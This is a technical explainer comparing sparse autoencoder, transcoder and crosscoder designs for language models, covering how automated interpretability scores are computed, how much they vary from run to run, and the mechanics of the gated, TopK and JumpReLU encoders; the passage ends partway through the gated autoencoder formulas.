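# Interpretability scores across sparse autoencoder, transcoder and crosscoder variants

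## The dictionaries being compared and how their latents are scored

Automated interpretability scores measure how well a short, plain-language description predicts when a small part of a neural network is active. One language model writes the description, a second uses it to predict where the part is active, and the score reflects the accuracy of those predictions. Researchers apply these scores mostly to sparse dictionaries, which are extra layers that represent a language model's internal activity using thousands or millions of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Since 2023, researchers have proposed at least a dozen dictionary designs, and they often cite better latent scores as an argument for a new one. Judging that argument requires knowing how the designs differ and how the scores are calculated.

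### Why activations need breaking up

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which each block of the model reads and adds to. Each block contains a feed-forward network, the MLP layer, whose individual units are neurons. Researchers call the vector of numbers at any one point in the model an activation.

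Interpreting single neurons mostly fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features (roughly, distinct properties of the text) than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory. In its simplest version, an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one per feature. A space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to each other. If there are more than m features, some directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them also picks up a little of the features it overlaps with. This interference stays rare and small as long as only a few features are present at a time.

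For example, suppose two features each occur rarely and the network has only one number to store both. The network can store the first as a positive value and the second as a negative value. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, then recovers the first feature correctly unless both occur at once. Applying the ReLU to the number with its sign flipped recovers the second. Shi and colleagues note that as the features get rarer, the error of a ReLU readout approaches zero, whereas any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

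If activations contain features in this way, recovering them takes more directions than the activation's m dimensions. Principal component analysis and related methods return at most m directions, while a sparse dictionary can return more. Training does not guarantee that the extra directions match the features the model uses, which is a good reason to use the neutral word "latent".

### The basic autoencoder

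A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary that learns to reproduce the same activation that it reads. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for such dictionaries, give the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The encoder uses the matrix W_E and the bias b_E to turn the activation x into h, a much longer list with one entry per latent. The ReLU sets every negative entry to zero, and a latent fires on a token when its entry in h is above zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_D is one latent's direction in the space of activations. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the columns for the latents that fire, each multiplied by its latent's entry in h, plus the bias b_D.

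Training adjusts these matrices and biases to lower the loss over many activations, which SAEBench takes from 500 million tokens of text. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ, chosen by the researcher, times the L1 norm of h, which is the sum of h's entries because none is negative. The columns of W_D keep a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking h and enlarging W_D, without making h any sparser.

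A dictionary's width is the number of latents it has. Its L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. In a dictionary with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 80, an average of one latent in 200 fires on each token. A larger λ lowers L0 but raises reconstruction error, so papers on new designs usually plot L0 against reconstruction error.

Besides squared error, a second measure of reconstruction is how much worse the model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x. Karvonen and colleagues express this as "loss recovered", (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀), where H_orig is the model's ordinary prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. If H_orig were 3.0, H* 3.35 and H₀ 10.0, the loss recovered would be 95 percent.

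A dictionary can have good L0 and reconstruction without having meaningful latents, which is why latents are also scored for interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide dictionary, which could assign each activation its own latent and reach an L0 of 1 with perfect reconstruction, yet explain nothing.

The L1 norm in the loss stands in for L0, the number of latents that fire. L0 changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and the basic recipe penalises the sum of the latents' strengths instead. This penalty also shrinks the strengths. Suppose an activation is exactly *a* times the direction of one latent. Reconstructing it with strength *h* gives a loss of (*a* − *h*)² + λ*h*, which is lowest at *h* = *a* − λ/2. The latent is therefore too weak by λ/2 whenever it fires, and it does not fire at all when *a* is smaller than λ/2.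 Several later designs were meant to remove this shrinkage.

Width and L0 also affect the scores. In SAEBench, interpretability scores generally rose with width and were often higher at a lower L0. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, likewise found higher scores for dictionaries with more latents, and slightly higher scores for autoencoders on the residual stream than for those on MLP outputs. The effect of width is not quite settled, because van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, cite work by Puri and colleagues in which larger dictionaries scored lower. Comparing two designs at different widths, sparsities or places in the model therefore mixes the effect of the design with the effects of those differences.

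### What each variant changes

Designers have changed how the dictionary enforces sparsity, how the loss is arranged, and what the dictionary reads and predicts. Shi et al. and Karvonen et al. describe most of the designs below. The years given are those of first public appearance, which for some designs is a year before the conference version.

| Part changed | Dictionary | Year | The change in one line |
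|---|---|---|---|
| (starting point) | ReLU autoencoder | 2023 | L1 penalty on the latents, as in the formula above |
| Sparsity | Gated | 2024 | One path decides whether a latent fires, another sets its strength, and the penalty falls only on the first |
| Sparsity | TopK | 2024 | Keeps the k strongest latents on every token and drops the L1 penalty |
| Sparsity | BatchTopK | 2024 | Keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch, so the average is k but single tokens can have more or fewer |
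| Sparsity | JumpReLU | 2024 | Learns a threshold for each latent and penalises L0 directly |
| Sparsity | P-anneal | 2024 | Replaces the L1 norm by one that comes closer to a count as training goes on |
| Loss | End-to-end | 2024 | Penalises changes in the model's output in place of errors in the activation |
| Loss | Matryoshka | 2024 | Requires nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own |
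| Input and target | Transcoder | 2024 | Reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output |
| Input and target | Skip transcoder | 2025 | Adds a direct linear path from input to output |
| Input and target | Crosscoder | 2024 | Shares one set of latents across several layers or several models |
| Input and target | Cross-layer transcoder | 2025 | Reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

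One autoencoder can combine several of these changes. For instance, the Matryoshka autoencoders in SAEBench use a nested loss and select their latents by BatchTopK. The plain BatchTopK autoencoder is therefore the natural control for the nested loss, because a comparison with the ReLU autoencoder would mix the effects of the nested loss and BatchTopK.

Reconstruction errors are comparable only between dictionaries with the same target. A transcoder for an MLP layer and an autoencoder on that layer's output both try to produce the output, so their errors can be compared, although the transcoder's task is harder because it must predict the output from the layer's input, while the autoencoder is given the output itself. Neither error can be compared with that of an autoencoder on the residual stream, which has a different target.

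The interpretability score has no such restriction. It requires only a record of where in a text each latent fires, which every dictionary in the table provides. Even a crosscoder latent that writes to a dozen layers has a single activation strength per token. But the score doesn't depend on the decoder, so a latent that fires on a describable pattern can score well even if what it writes is useless.

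### From a latent to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI developed the procedure for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), before most of the dictionaries existed. They used GPT-4 to write and judge descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller model. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, but that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Two versions of the procedure are now common for latents, one by Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, and a smaller one in SAEBench. Both follow the same steps.

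To score latents, researchers first run the model and the dictionary over a corpus and record where each latent fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text in pieces of 256 tokens, and SAEBench uses 2 million tokens. Even with 10 million tokens, a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, had 15 percent of latents in an average layer that never fired and 30 percent that fired 200 times or fewer. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents for the same model, only about 10 percent fired that rarely. So with a fixed amount of text, a wider dictionary has a larger share of latents that fire too rarely to be tested properly.

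Next, a language model called the explainer receives passages on which the latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and describes what they have in common in a phrase or sentence. In the main set-up of Paulo and colleagues, it receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, along with the latent's strength on each active token. A latent that tracks something longer than 32 tokens, such as the topic of a chapter, will tend to get a poor description simply because the passages are too short.

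The researcher then builds a test set from passages where the latent fires and passages where it does not. Paulo and colleagues use 100 of each, with the activating passages spread evenly over ten levels of strength. SAEBench uses 14 passages per latent: two where the latent fires most strongly, two drawn with a preference for strong firing, and ten chosen at random.

The scorer is another language model or a second call to the same one. It receives the description and the shuffled, unlabeled test passages. In Paulo and colleagues' version, it receives five passages at a time and returns a list of ones and zeros. Comparing its answers with the true labels gives the latent's score. The dictionary's score is the mean over a sample of latents, 1,000 in SAEBench.

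A description can fail this test by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers all the activating text, but low precision because it also covers much text on which the latent doesn't fire. "The word stop after don't" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't". A test set needs both activating and non-activating passages to expose both errors.

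### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

Scores differ in what they ask of the scorer.

In detection, the scorer decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage, without having to identify the token. The chance level is 0.5 when there are equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. Paulo and colleagues tested this with randomly assigned descriptions and found a median score of 0.51. The middle half of those scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.58, which shows how much a single latent's score can vary by chance.

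Fuzzing marks some tokens in each test passage, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that fit the description. The marked tokens are those on which the latent fires in the true cases, and other tokens in the false cases. Chance is again 0.5 for a balanced set, and random descriptions again had a median of 0.51.

Simulation is the original method of Bills and colleagues. The scorer predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real strengths. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0. The correlation ignores overall scale, so if a latent has strengths 0, 0, 8, 0 on four tokens and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, the score is 1. If the scorer also predicts 10 for the second token, the score drops to 0.58.

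Researchers have traditionally run simulation on a mixture of the most strongly activating passages and random ones. EleutherAI considers it biased towards recall, so that it penalizes overly broad descriptions too little. Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each with the open model Llama 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and about $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

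The three scores measure related but different things. Over 800 descriptions, Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. Fuzzing correlated best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Two scores that take less compute, one based on text embeddings and the other on the scorer's prediction loss on the text, reached only 0.32 and 0.34.

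Individual latents show why the scores disagree. One latent in Gemma 2 9B fires on linking verbs, mostly "is", and its description was verbs that link a subject to additional information in a formal or descriptive tone. The scorer easily recognised a marked "is", so the latent scored 0.9 on fuzzing. It scored only 0.43 on detection, where the scorer saw whole passages and could not tell which ones counted, because nearly all of them contain such a verb. Another latent fires on parts of web addresses that carry query parameters. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing, because marked links are easy to tell from marked non-links, but 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which pieces of the address were active. A design that improves one score therefore may not improve another, and a 0.7 on simulation is not comparable to a 0.7 on detection.

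### One latent worked through

A hypothetical latent fires on the word "bank" in passages about waterways. Given several examples, the explainer writes "references to rivers and riversides". The test set has 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages.

The scorer labels 40 of the 50 activating passages as activating. The ten it misses are about the banks of canals and lakes. It also gives that label to 5 of the 50 non-activating passages, which mention a river but no bank. With 40 hits and 45 correct rejections, the detection accuracy is 85 out of 100, or 0.85. Recall is 40 out of 50, or 0.80, and precision is 40 out of 45, or 0.89.

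Some studies report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly drawn activating passage higher than a randomly drawn non-activating one, with a tie counting as half. In the example, the scorer rates the activating passage higher with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. It gives both passages the same answer with probability 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, half of which is 0.13. The AUC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, the same as the accuracy.

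They agree only because the test set is balanced. With the SAEBench mix of 4 activating and 10 random passages, and assuming that the latent is silent on the random ones, the same scorer would get 3.2 + 9 = 12.2 of 14 right on average. The accuracy is then 0.87, while the AUC stays at 0.85. The difference is far larger for a useless scorer. One that always answers no has an AUC of 0.5 in any mix, but in the SAEBench mix its accuracy is 10 out of 14, or 0.71. (A scorer that says yes to four passages picked at random would land at 0.59.)

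So the floor for SAEBench accuracy is much higher than it appears. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used this procedure to measure a mean of 0.820 for a well-known dictionary of 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. A scorer that never raised a false alarm and recognised only three in eight activating passages would reach 0.82 on SAEBench, but 0.69 on a balanced test set. The proportions of false alarms and missed activating passages can't be determined from the published mean, and it would be a mistake to compare that mean with a balanced detection score or with the AUC that van der Ben and colleagues call detection.

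Balanced test sets also make descriptions look more accurate than they would be on ordinary text. Most latents fire on less than 0.1 percent of the data, according to Paulo and colleagues. Suppose the "bank" latent fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the scorer keeps its false alarm rate of 10 percent on ordinary text. Among 1,000 passages, it would have an 80 percent chance of finding the one real case and would raise about 100 false alarms, so its precision would be below 1 percent. A description with a detection accuracy of 0.85 can therefore separate activating from non-activating passages fairly well in a balanced set and still be a poor guide to where the latent fires in ordinary text.

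### What the score depends on besides the dictionary

The first choice is which latents to score, since no one scores all of them when a dictionary has tens of thousands. The mean score varies somewhat with the sample. For a dictionary of 65,000 latents, Chanin got a mean score of 0.839 over five runs that each used a new sample of 1,000 latents, and 0.846 over five runs that all used the same 1,000. Runs with new samples also differ from one another by a few thousandths.

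Scores also depend on how latents are sampled. SAEBench samples only latents that still fire, so a dictionary does not lose points for dead ones. Shi and colleagues cite work on TopK autoencoders in which up to 90 percent of latents died at large widths without countermeasures. Each sampled latent counts equally, however often it fires.

The choice of corpus also affects which latents are scored. Among the latents that van der Ben and colleagues picked from a dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M, 258 fired at least once on their sample of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but only 215 did on Wikipedia. Requiring ten activating passages per latent excluded 51 percent of their latents on a larger model, Apertus-8B. Such a strict requirement removes the rare latents and leaves a different and possibly easier population.

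Scores also depend on which passages the explainer sees and which are used in the test. If the explainer sees only the strongest activations, its description tends to be crisp but too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that fires on "buffer" and related words. Given only the top examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects, which scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. When it saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93.

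Averaged over some 500 latents, descriptions based on examples sampled from the whole range scored higher than those based on the top examples, but this did not hold for every latent. For a latent about food, the mixed examples led the explainer to describe prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection. The description from the top examples scored 0.89 on both.

That advantage shows up only if the test includes weak activations, because descriptions written from the top examples lose accuracy quickly as the latent's activation weakens. The four activating passages in SAEBench are weighted towards strong activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found the same weakness in the original work on GPT-2. They took the 0.6 percent of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as best explained, treated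 the descriptions as predictions of when the neurons fire, and judged them far from faithful.

The choice of non-activating passages probably affects a test's difficulty the most. Random passages are the usual choice, but they provide a weak contrast. If the explainer described the invented latent simply as "the word bank", the scorer would make almost no false alarms, because hardly any random passage contains that word. The description would score close to 1 even though it omits that the latent ignores banks that hold money. If the 50 random passages were replaced with 50 about savings and loans, the scorer would wrongly mark nearly all of them as activating, and accuracy would fall to about 0.5 for the same latent and description.

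Paulo and colleagues write that randomly chosen contrast passages cannot show whether a latent fires on a token in general or only in a certain context, and that this problem grows as dictionaries get wider and their latents more specific. For example, a dictionary that splits "bank" into five fine-grained latents can get a high score for each one, even if their descriptions are nearly identical. They suggest using passages that activate similar latents as the contrast instead, with similarity measured between decoder directions. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions failed to distinguish between such similar latents.

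## How large a difference in score must be to count

If a researcher scores the same dictionary twice, the two scores will differ slightly because the second run picks other latents, the explainer words its descriptions differently, and the scorer changes some of its answers. This variation is the reseed noise, and a gap between two designs is informative only if it is larger than that noise. Chanin measured the reseed noise for the SAEBench interpretability score.

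### Five runs on each of four dictionaries

Chanin ran the standard procedure five times on each of four public autoencoders for the residual stream. Each run used its own random seed, scored 1,000 latents and reused no stored activations. Chanin then did a second series of five runs, all on the same 1,000 latents, to remove the noise from picking latents. The standard deviation (SD) in the table is the typical distance between one run and the mean of the five.

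| Model and layer | Width | Mean, new latents | SD | Mean, same latents | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65,000 | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.846 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,000 | 0.820 | 0.003 | 0.829 | 0.003 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 32,000 | 0.868 | 0.003 | 0.867 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 32,000 | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0.858 | 0.003 |

The mean score is quite repeatable, with an SD of at most half a percent of the mean. Another SAEBench test, which measures the effect of switching off 50 latents, had an SD of 23 percent of its mean on the first dictionary.

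The SAEBench team had published a score of 0.828 from a separate run for the dictionary with 16,000 latents, which is 0.008 above Chanin's mean. That difference is more than twice the SD, but it could still be due to chance. A single run has to differ from a mean of five runs by about 0.009 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### The threshold for two single scores

Suppose a researcher scores dictionaries A and B once each. If each score has a variance of σ² from run to run, the difference between them has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2 × σ. If the two dictionaries had equal true scores, 95 percent of differences would lie within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, of zero.

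The researcher doesn't know σ, however, and has only an estimate of it, s, from five runs. The usual correction is to replace 1.96 with a value from the t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution to allow for the error in s. Five runs leave four degrees of freedom, for which the value is 2.776:

threshold = t(0.025, 4) × s × √2 ≈ 3.93 s

With s = 0.004, the threshold is about 0.016. In a run on 1,000 latents with 14 passages each, the scorer gives 14,000 yes-or-no answers, so a difference of 0.016 means 224 more correct answers.

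The 0.016 threshold is approximate. With only five runs, the 95 percent interval for σ is 0.6 s to 2.9 s, or about 0.002 to 0.012. The calculation also assumes that A and B are equally noisy. If all four of Chanin's dictionaries share the same σ, pooling their runs gives an s of about 0.0035 with 16 degrees of freedom, and the threshold falls to about 0.011. The 0.016 threshold is therefore somewhat cautious, and differences between 0.011 and 0.016 are inconclusive.

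Even with a correct threshold, one in twenty comparisons between equally good dictionaries will exceed it by chance. SAEBench compares seven designs, or 21 pairs, so at a given width and sparsity about one pair would exceed the threshold even if all seven were equally good. A single pair that barely exceeds it is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, much weaker than a gap that recurs at several widths or sparsities. A difference below the threshold does not show that two dictionaries are equal. If the true difference were exactly 0.016, about half of single comparisons would come out below it.

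Repeating the scoring lowers the threshold. If a researcher scores each dictionary S times and compares the averages, Chanin gives the formula as

threshold = t(0.025, 2S − 2) × s × √(2/S)

where s now comes from the runs on both dictionaries. The formula gives 2.27 s for three runs each and 1.46 s for five. Chanin's text has 1.6 s and 1.0 s instead, which are the values of t/√S, so the factor √2 seems to have dropped out. With s = 0.004, the correct thresholds are about 0.009 for three runs and 0.006 for five.

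By that standard, the gap of 0.019 between the two Gemma dictionaries in the table is much larger than the noise. Wider dictionaries tend to score higher, which is consistent with this gap, but the two dictionaries may also differ in L0. Repeats are also cheap, as Chanin spent about $30 on the language model calls for all the interpretability scores in the reseed experiment.

### Noise from the latents and noise from the judge

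The SD across runs with fixed latents reflects noise from the explainer, the scorer and any change in the passages they see. Runs with new latents also have noise from the choice of latents. The variances of independent sources of noise add, so subtracting the squared SD of the fixed-latent runs from that of the new-latent runs leaves the variance due to the choice of latents.

For the Gemma dictionary with 65,000 latents, the choice of latents would account for three quarters of the variance, with an SD of about 0.0035 (√(0.004² − 0.002²)). For the one with 16,000 latents, it would account for none of the variance, because both SDs are 0.003. Averaged over all four dictionaries, it would account for about half.

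Five runs are too few to tell whether the SDs differ. Two SDs from five runs each have to differ by a factor of about three to be significantly different at the 95 percent level, and the largest factor in the table is two. Rounding to three decimals adds error, since an SD printed as 0.002 could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025.

The means suggest that the zero for the smaller Gemma dictionary is due to chance. Its fixed set of latents scored 0.829 on average, three SDs above the 0.820 for newly drawn sets. The fixed set evidently contained latents that were easier to describe than most, so the choice of latents must affect the score.

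Researchers comparing designs can reduce the noise from sampling latents only by scoring more latents or averaging over several samples. They cannot fix the same set of latents for every design, because latent 500 in one dictionary does not correspond to latent 500 in another.

### Fewer latents, larger thresholds

Many studies score far fewer than 1,000 latents, but Chanin's result also gives a rough threshold for these smaller samples, because the noise in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of latents. If a mean over 1,000 latents has an SD of 0.004, scores for single latents have an SD of 0.004 × √1000, or about 0.13, and a mean over n latents has an SD of about 0.13/√n.

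| Latents scored per dictionary | Threshold if the spread is exactly right (2.77) | Threshold allowing for only five runs (3.93) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| 128 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

With 50 latents, the smallest difference in score that can count is about 0.05. That is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest mean scores among Chanin's four dictionaries, which are for three different language models.

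Two other results support a spread of about this size. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) scored all the latents of two dictionaries by detection and found a mean of 0.72, with a quarter below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80. In a normal distribution, quartiles that far apart correspond to an SD of 0.13. The close match is partly luck, because their test used 200 passages per latent instead of 14, so chance contributed less to each score and real differences between latents contributed more.

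The second result comes from Chanin, who also scored the smaller Gemma dictionary with only 200 latents per run. The SD over three runs was 0.010, slightly above the 0.007 to 0.009 predicted by the square-root rule. But the mean fell from 0.820 to 0.790. A smaller random sample makes a mean noisier but should not lower it, so another setting probably differed too. Scores from two configurations of the same benchmark are therefore not safe to compare, even for a single dictionary.

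These thresholds apply to the SAEBench score with its usual judge, GPT-4o mini. For studies that use other scoring methods and don't report their own spread, the table is only a rough guide. A detection test with more passages, for example, has less random variation in each latent's score.

### Training the same design again

Reseed noise applies to a single trained dictionary, but a claim about a design covers every dictionary that the training recipe could produce. Training starts from random weights, and if those weights affect which latents the dictionary learns, a fair test must also include the variation between training runs.

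They affect it a great deal. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.)

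Two dictionaries trained from different seeds shared only 42 percent of their latents. Among nine such dictionaries, about 35 percent of the latents in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds shared 30 percent.

A later and larger experiment found more agreement between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Their criterion was looser, requiring a match only between decoder directions, and their dictionaries were half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's. The two results are probably compatible, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries.

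The seed matters more for some designs than for others. In the GPT-2 experiment, 76 to 81 percent of the latents in ReLU autoencoders recurred in at least 95 percent of runs, compared with 60 to 62 percent for JumpReLU and 50 to 62 percent for TopK. However, the ReLU autoencoders had worse reconstruction at similar sparsity. Transcoders depend on the seed too. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found strong matches in a second training run for 9,800 of the 32,000 latents in one transcoder, but for only 22,000 of the million latents in another. Most of the matched latents corresponded to single neurons of the MLP layer.

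The mean score need not change much from one training seed to the next, even if the latents do, because different latents can be equally easy to describe. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In a BatchTopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of latents had a close match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. The interpretability scores did not rise steadily in the same way, and in several settings the dictionaries trained on less data scored higher.

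Paulo and Belrose found that latents that recur across runs tend to score better, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the GPT-2 experiment, perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among latents that recurred in nearly every run as among those that recurred in almost none. The latents that seldom recurred often responded to fragments of spelling, and 39 percent of their descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11 percent for the recurring ones.

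Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the latents that recurred most often and trained it briefly. It scored 0.850 on the SAEBench procedure, compared with 0.818 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The gap of 0.032 is twice the threshold of 0.016, though they used a different judge, Qwen3-32B, whose noise may differ. The new dictionary also drew on many training runs, so the comparison does not control for training effort. Still, the result suggests that a training run that happens to produce more of the recurring latents will score somewhat higher.

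Scoring a dictionary more often does not reduce this variation. Let τ² be the variance in the true mean score between training runs of one design. If a researcher trains each design once and scores each dictionary S times, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2(τ² + σ²/S). Increasing S shrinks only the second term. If τ were 0.004, for example, the threshold could not fall below 2.77 × 0.004, or 0.011, however large S was. Reducing the contribution of τ² requires training each design several times, which takes far more compute than rescoring.

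Few measurements of τ exist. In an experiment by Chanin with close variants of the Matryoshka design, the training seed accounted for 11 percent of the variance in interpretability scores and the choice of variant for 16 percent. Both percentages are imprecise because each variant had only three seeds. τ may matter less for designs that differ more. But a gap between two dictionaries that only just exceeds 0.016 shows at most that one scores higher than the other, and another pair trained with the same two recipes might not show the same ordering.

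### A precise mean of imprecise scores

Reseeding also keeps the corpus, the explainer and the scorer the same, so 0.016 is a threshold for comparing two dictionaries that went through the same procedure. It is too small for comparing scores from different papers.

The scores of single latents can vary between runs even when the mean is repeatable. SAEBench scores each latent on 14 passages, so a latent's score can only change in steps of 1/14, or about 0.07. Suppose the scorer has a probability of 0.84 of judging each passage correctly, independently of the others. The latent's score then has an SD of √(0.84 × 0.16 / 14), or about 0.10, from chance alone. Two latents would have to differ by about 0.27, or four of the 14 passages, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Averaging 1,000 such scores divides the SD by about 32, to 0.003, which is roughly what Chanin observed with fixed latents.

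van der Ben and colleagues observed the same contrast in practice: mean scores stayed fairly stable when they drew new passages, while the list of the highest-scoring latents changed almost completely under three of their four scoring methods. Someone who wants to pick out the most interpretable latents in a dictionary therefore needs a much longer test for each latent than someone who wants to compare two means. With 200 passages per latent, the SD from chance in the example falls from 0.10 to 0.03, and a difference of about 0.07 between two latents begins to count.

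## Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B

The gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders all appeared within a few months of each other in 2024, and their designers all wanted to avoid the side effects of the L1 penalty. That July, two years before Chanin measured the reseed noise, researchers at Google DeepMind compared the three on Gemma 2 9B and found little discernible difference in interpretability. The weight of this result depends on how much the designs differ and how small a gap the study could have detected.

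### Shrinkage and the double role of the ReLU

An L1 penalty makes firing latents too weak, by λ/2 in the simplest case. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured this shrinkage in trained dictionaries as the number by which one must divide all reconstructions to minimise the error, so 1 means no shrinkage. Two of the autoencoders read the output of an attention layer (the part of a block that moves information between tokens) in Gemma 7B, an earlier Google model. The ReLU autoencoder, with an L0 of 15, had a value of 0.72, and the gated autoencoder, with an L0 of 16, had a value of 1.01.

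Multiplying the strengths by a constant does not fully correct them, because the ReLU's cut-off determines both whether a latent fires and the point from which its strength is measured. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example. Suppose a latent's readout is around 2 when its feature is present, and varies around 0 with an SD of 1 when the feature is absent, because other features interfere. With the cut-off at 0, the strengths are right, but the latent fires in half the cases where the feature is absent. Moving the cut-off to 1 reduces these false firings to 16 percent, but a readout of 2 now gives a strength of 1. Doubling the strengths corrects this case, but a readout of 3 then gives a strength of 4 instead of 3.

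Shrinkage alone should hardly affect interpretability scores, because detection and fuzzing use only whether a latent fires, and the correlation used in simulation doesn't depend on overall scale. Weak false firings are a more plausible problem, because the L1 penalty on them is very small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues speculate that this is why weak activations in ReLU autoencoders are so noisy. If they are right, designs with a separate threshold should score higher, mainly in tests that include weak activations.

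### How each encoder decides which latents fire

All three designs keep the usual decoder. In TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, the encoder computes z = W_E x + b_E, with one entry z_i per latent, before applying any cut-off.

**TopK** keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

h_i = z_i if z_i is among the k largest entries of z, otherwise 0

The TopK autoencoder's loss has no sparsity penalty, so it doesn't push down the activations it keeps. In practice, researchers add a term to revive dead latents. The effective threshold is the k-th largest value, which changes from token to token.

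**JumpReLU** gives each latent a fixed threshold θ_i, which it learns in training:

h_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, otherwise 0

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₀

Here ‖h‖₀ is the number of latents that fire. If z is (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5), ReLU returns (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0), TopK with k = 1 returns (3.0, 0, 0, 0), and JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1 returns (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0).

The L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each latent that fires, whatever its strength, so weakening a latent doesn't reduce the penalty. If an activation is again exactly *a* times one latent's direction, dropping the latent adds *a*² to the error and removes λ from the penalty, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 0.25, the latent fires when *a* is above 0.5, and its strength is then *a*. An L1 penalty with λ = 1 also keeps the latent from firing below 0.5, but above that the latent's strength is only *a* − 0.5.

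The difficulty is training θ, because the loss on a single token does not change when θ moves slightly, unless z_i lies exactly at the threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, solved this by working out how the average loss changes:

∂E[loss]/∂θ_i = (E[2θ_i d_i·(x − x̂) | z_i = θ_i] − λ) × p_i(θ_i)

The vector d_i is the latent's decoder direction, and p_i(θ_i) is the density of z_i at the threshold. For each firing that a slightly higher threshold would remove, the expected value is the reconstruction error added and λ is the penalty avoided. Training estimates the difference between the two from tokens where z_i falls in a narrow window around θ_i, and moves the threshold until they are equal.

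**Gated** autoencoders compute two things from the same activation, a gate g and a strength:

g = W_gate x + b_gate

h = 1[g > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag x + b_mag)

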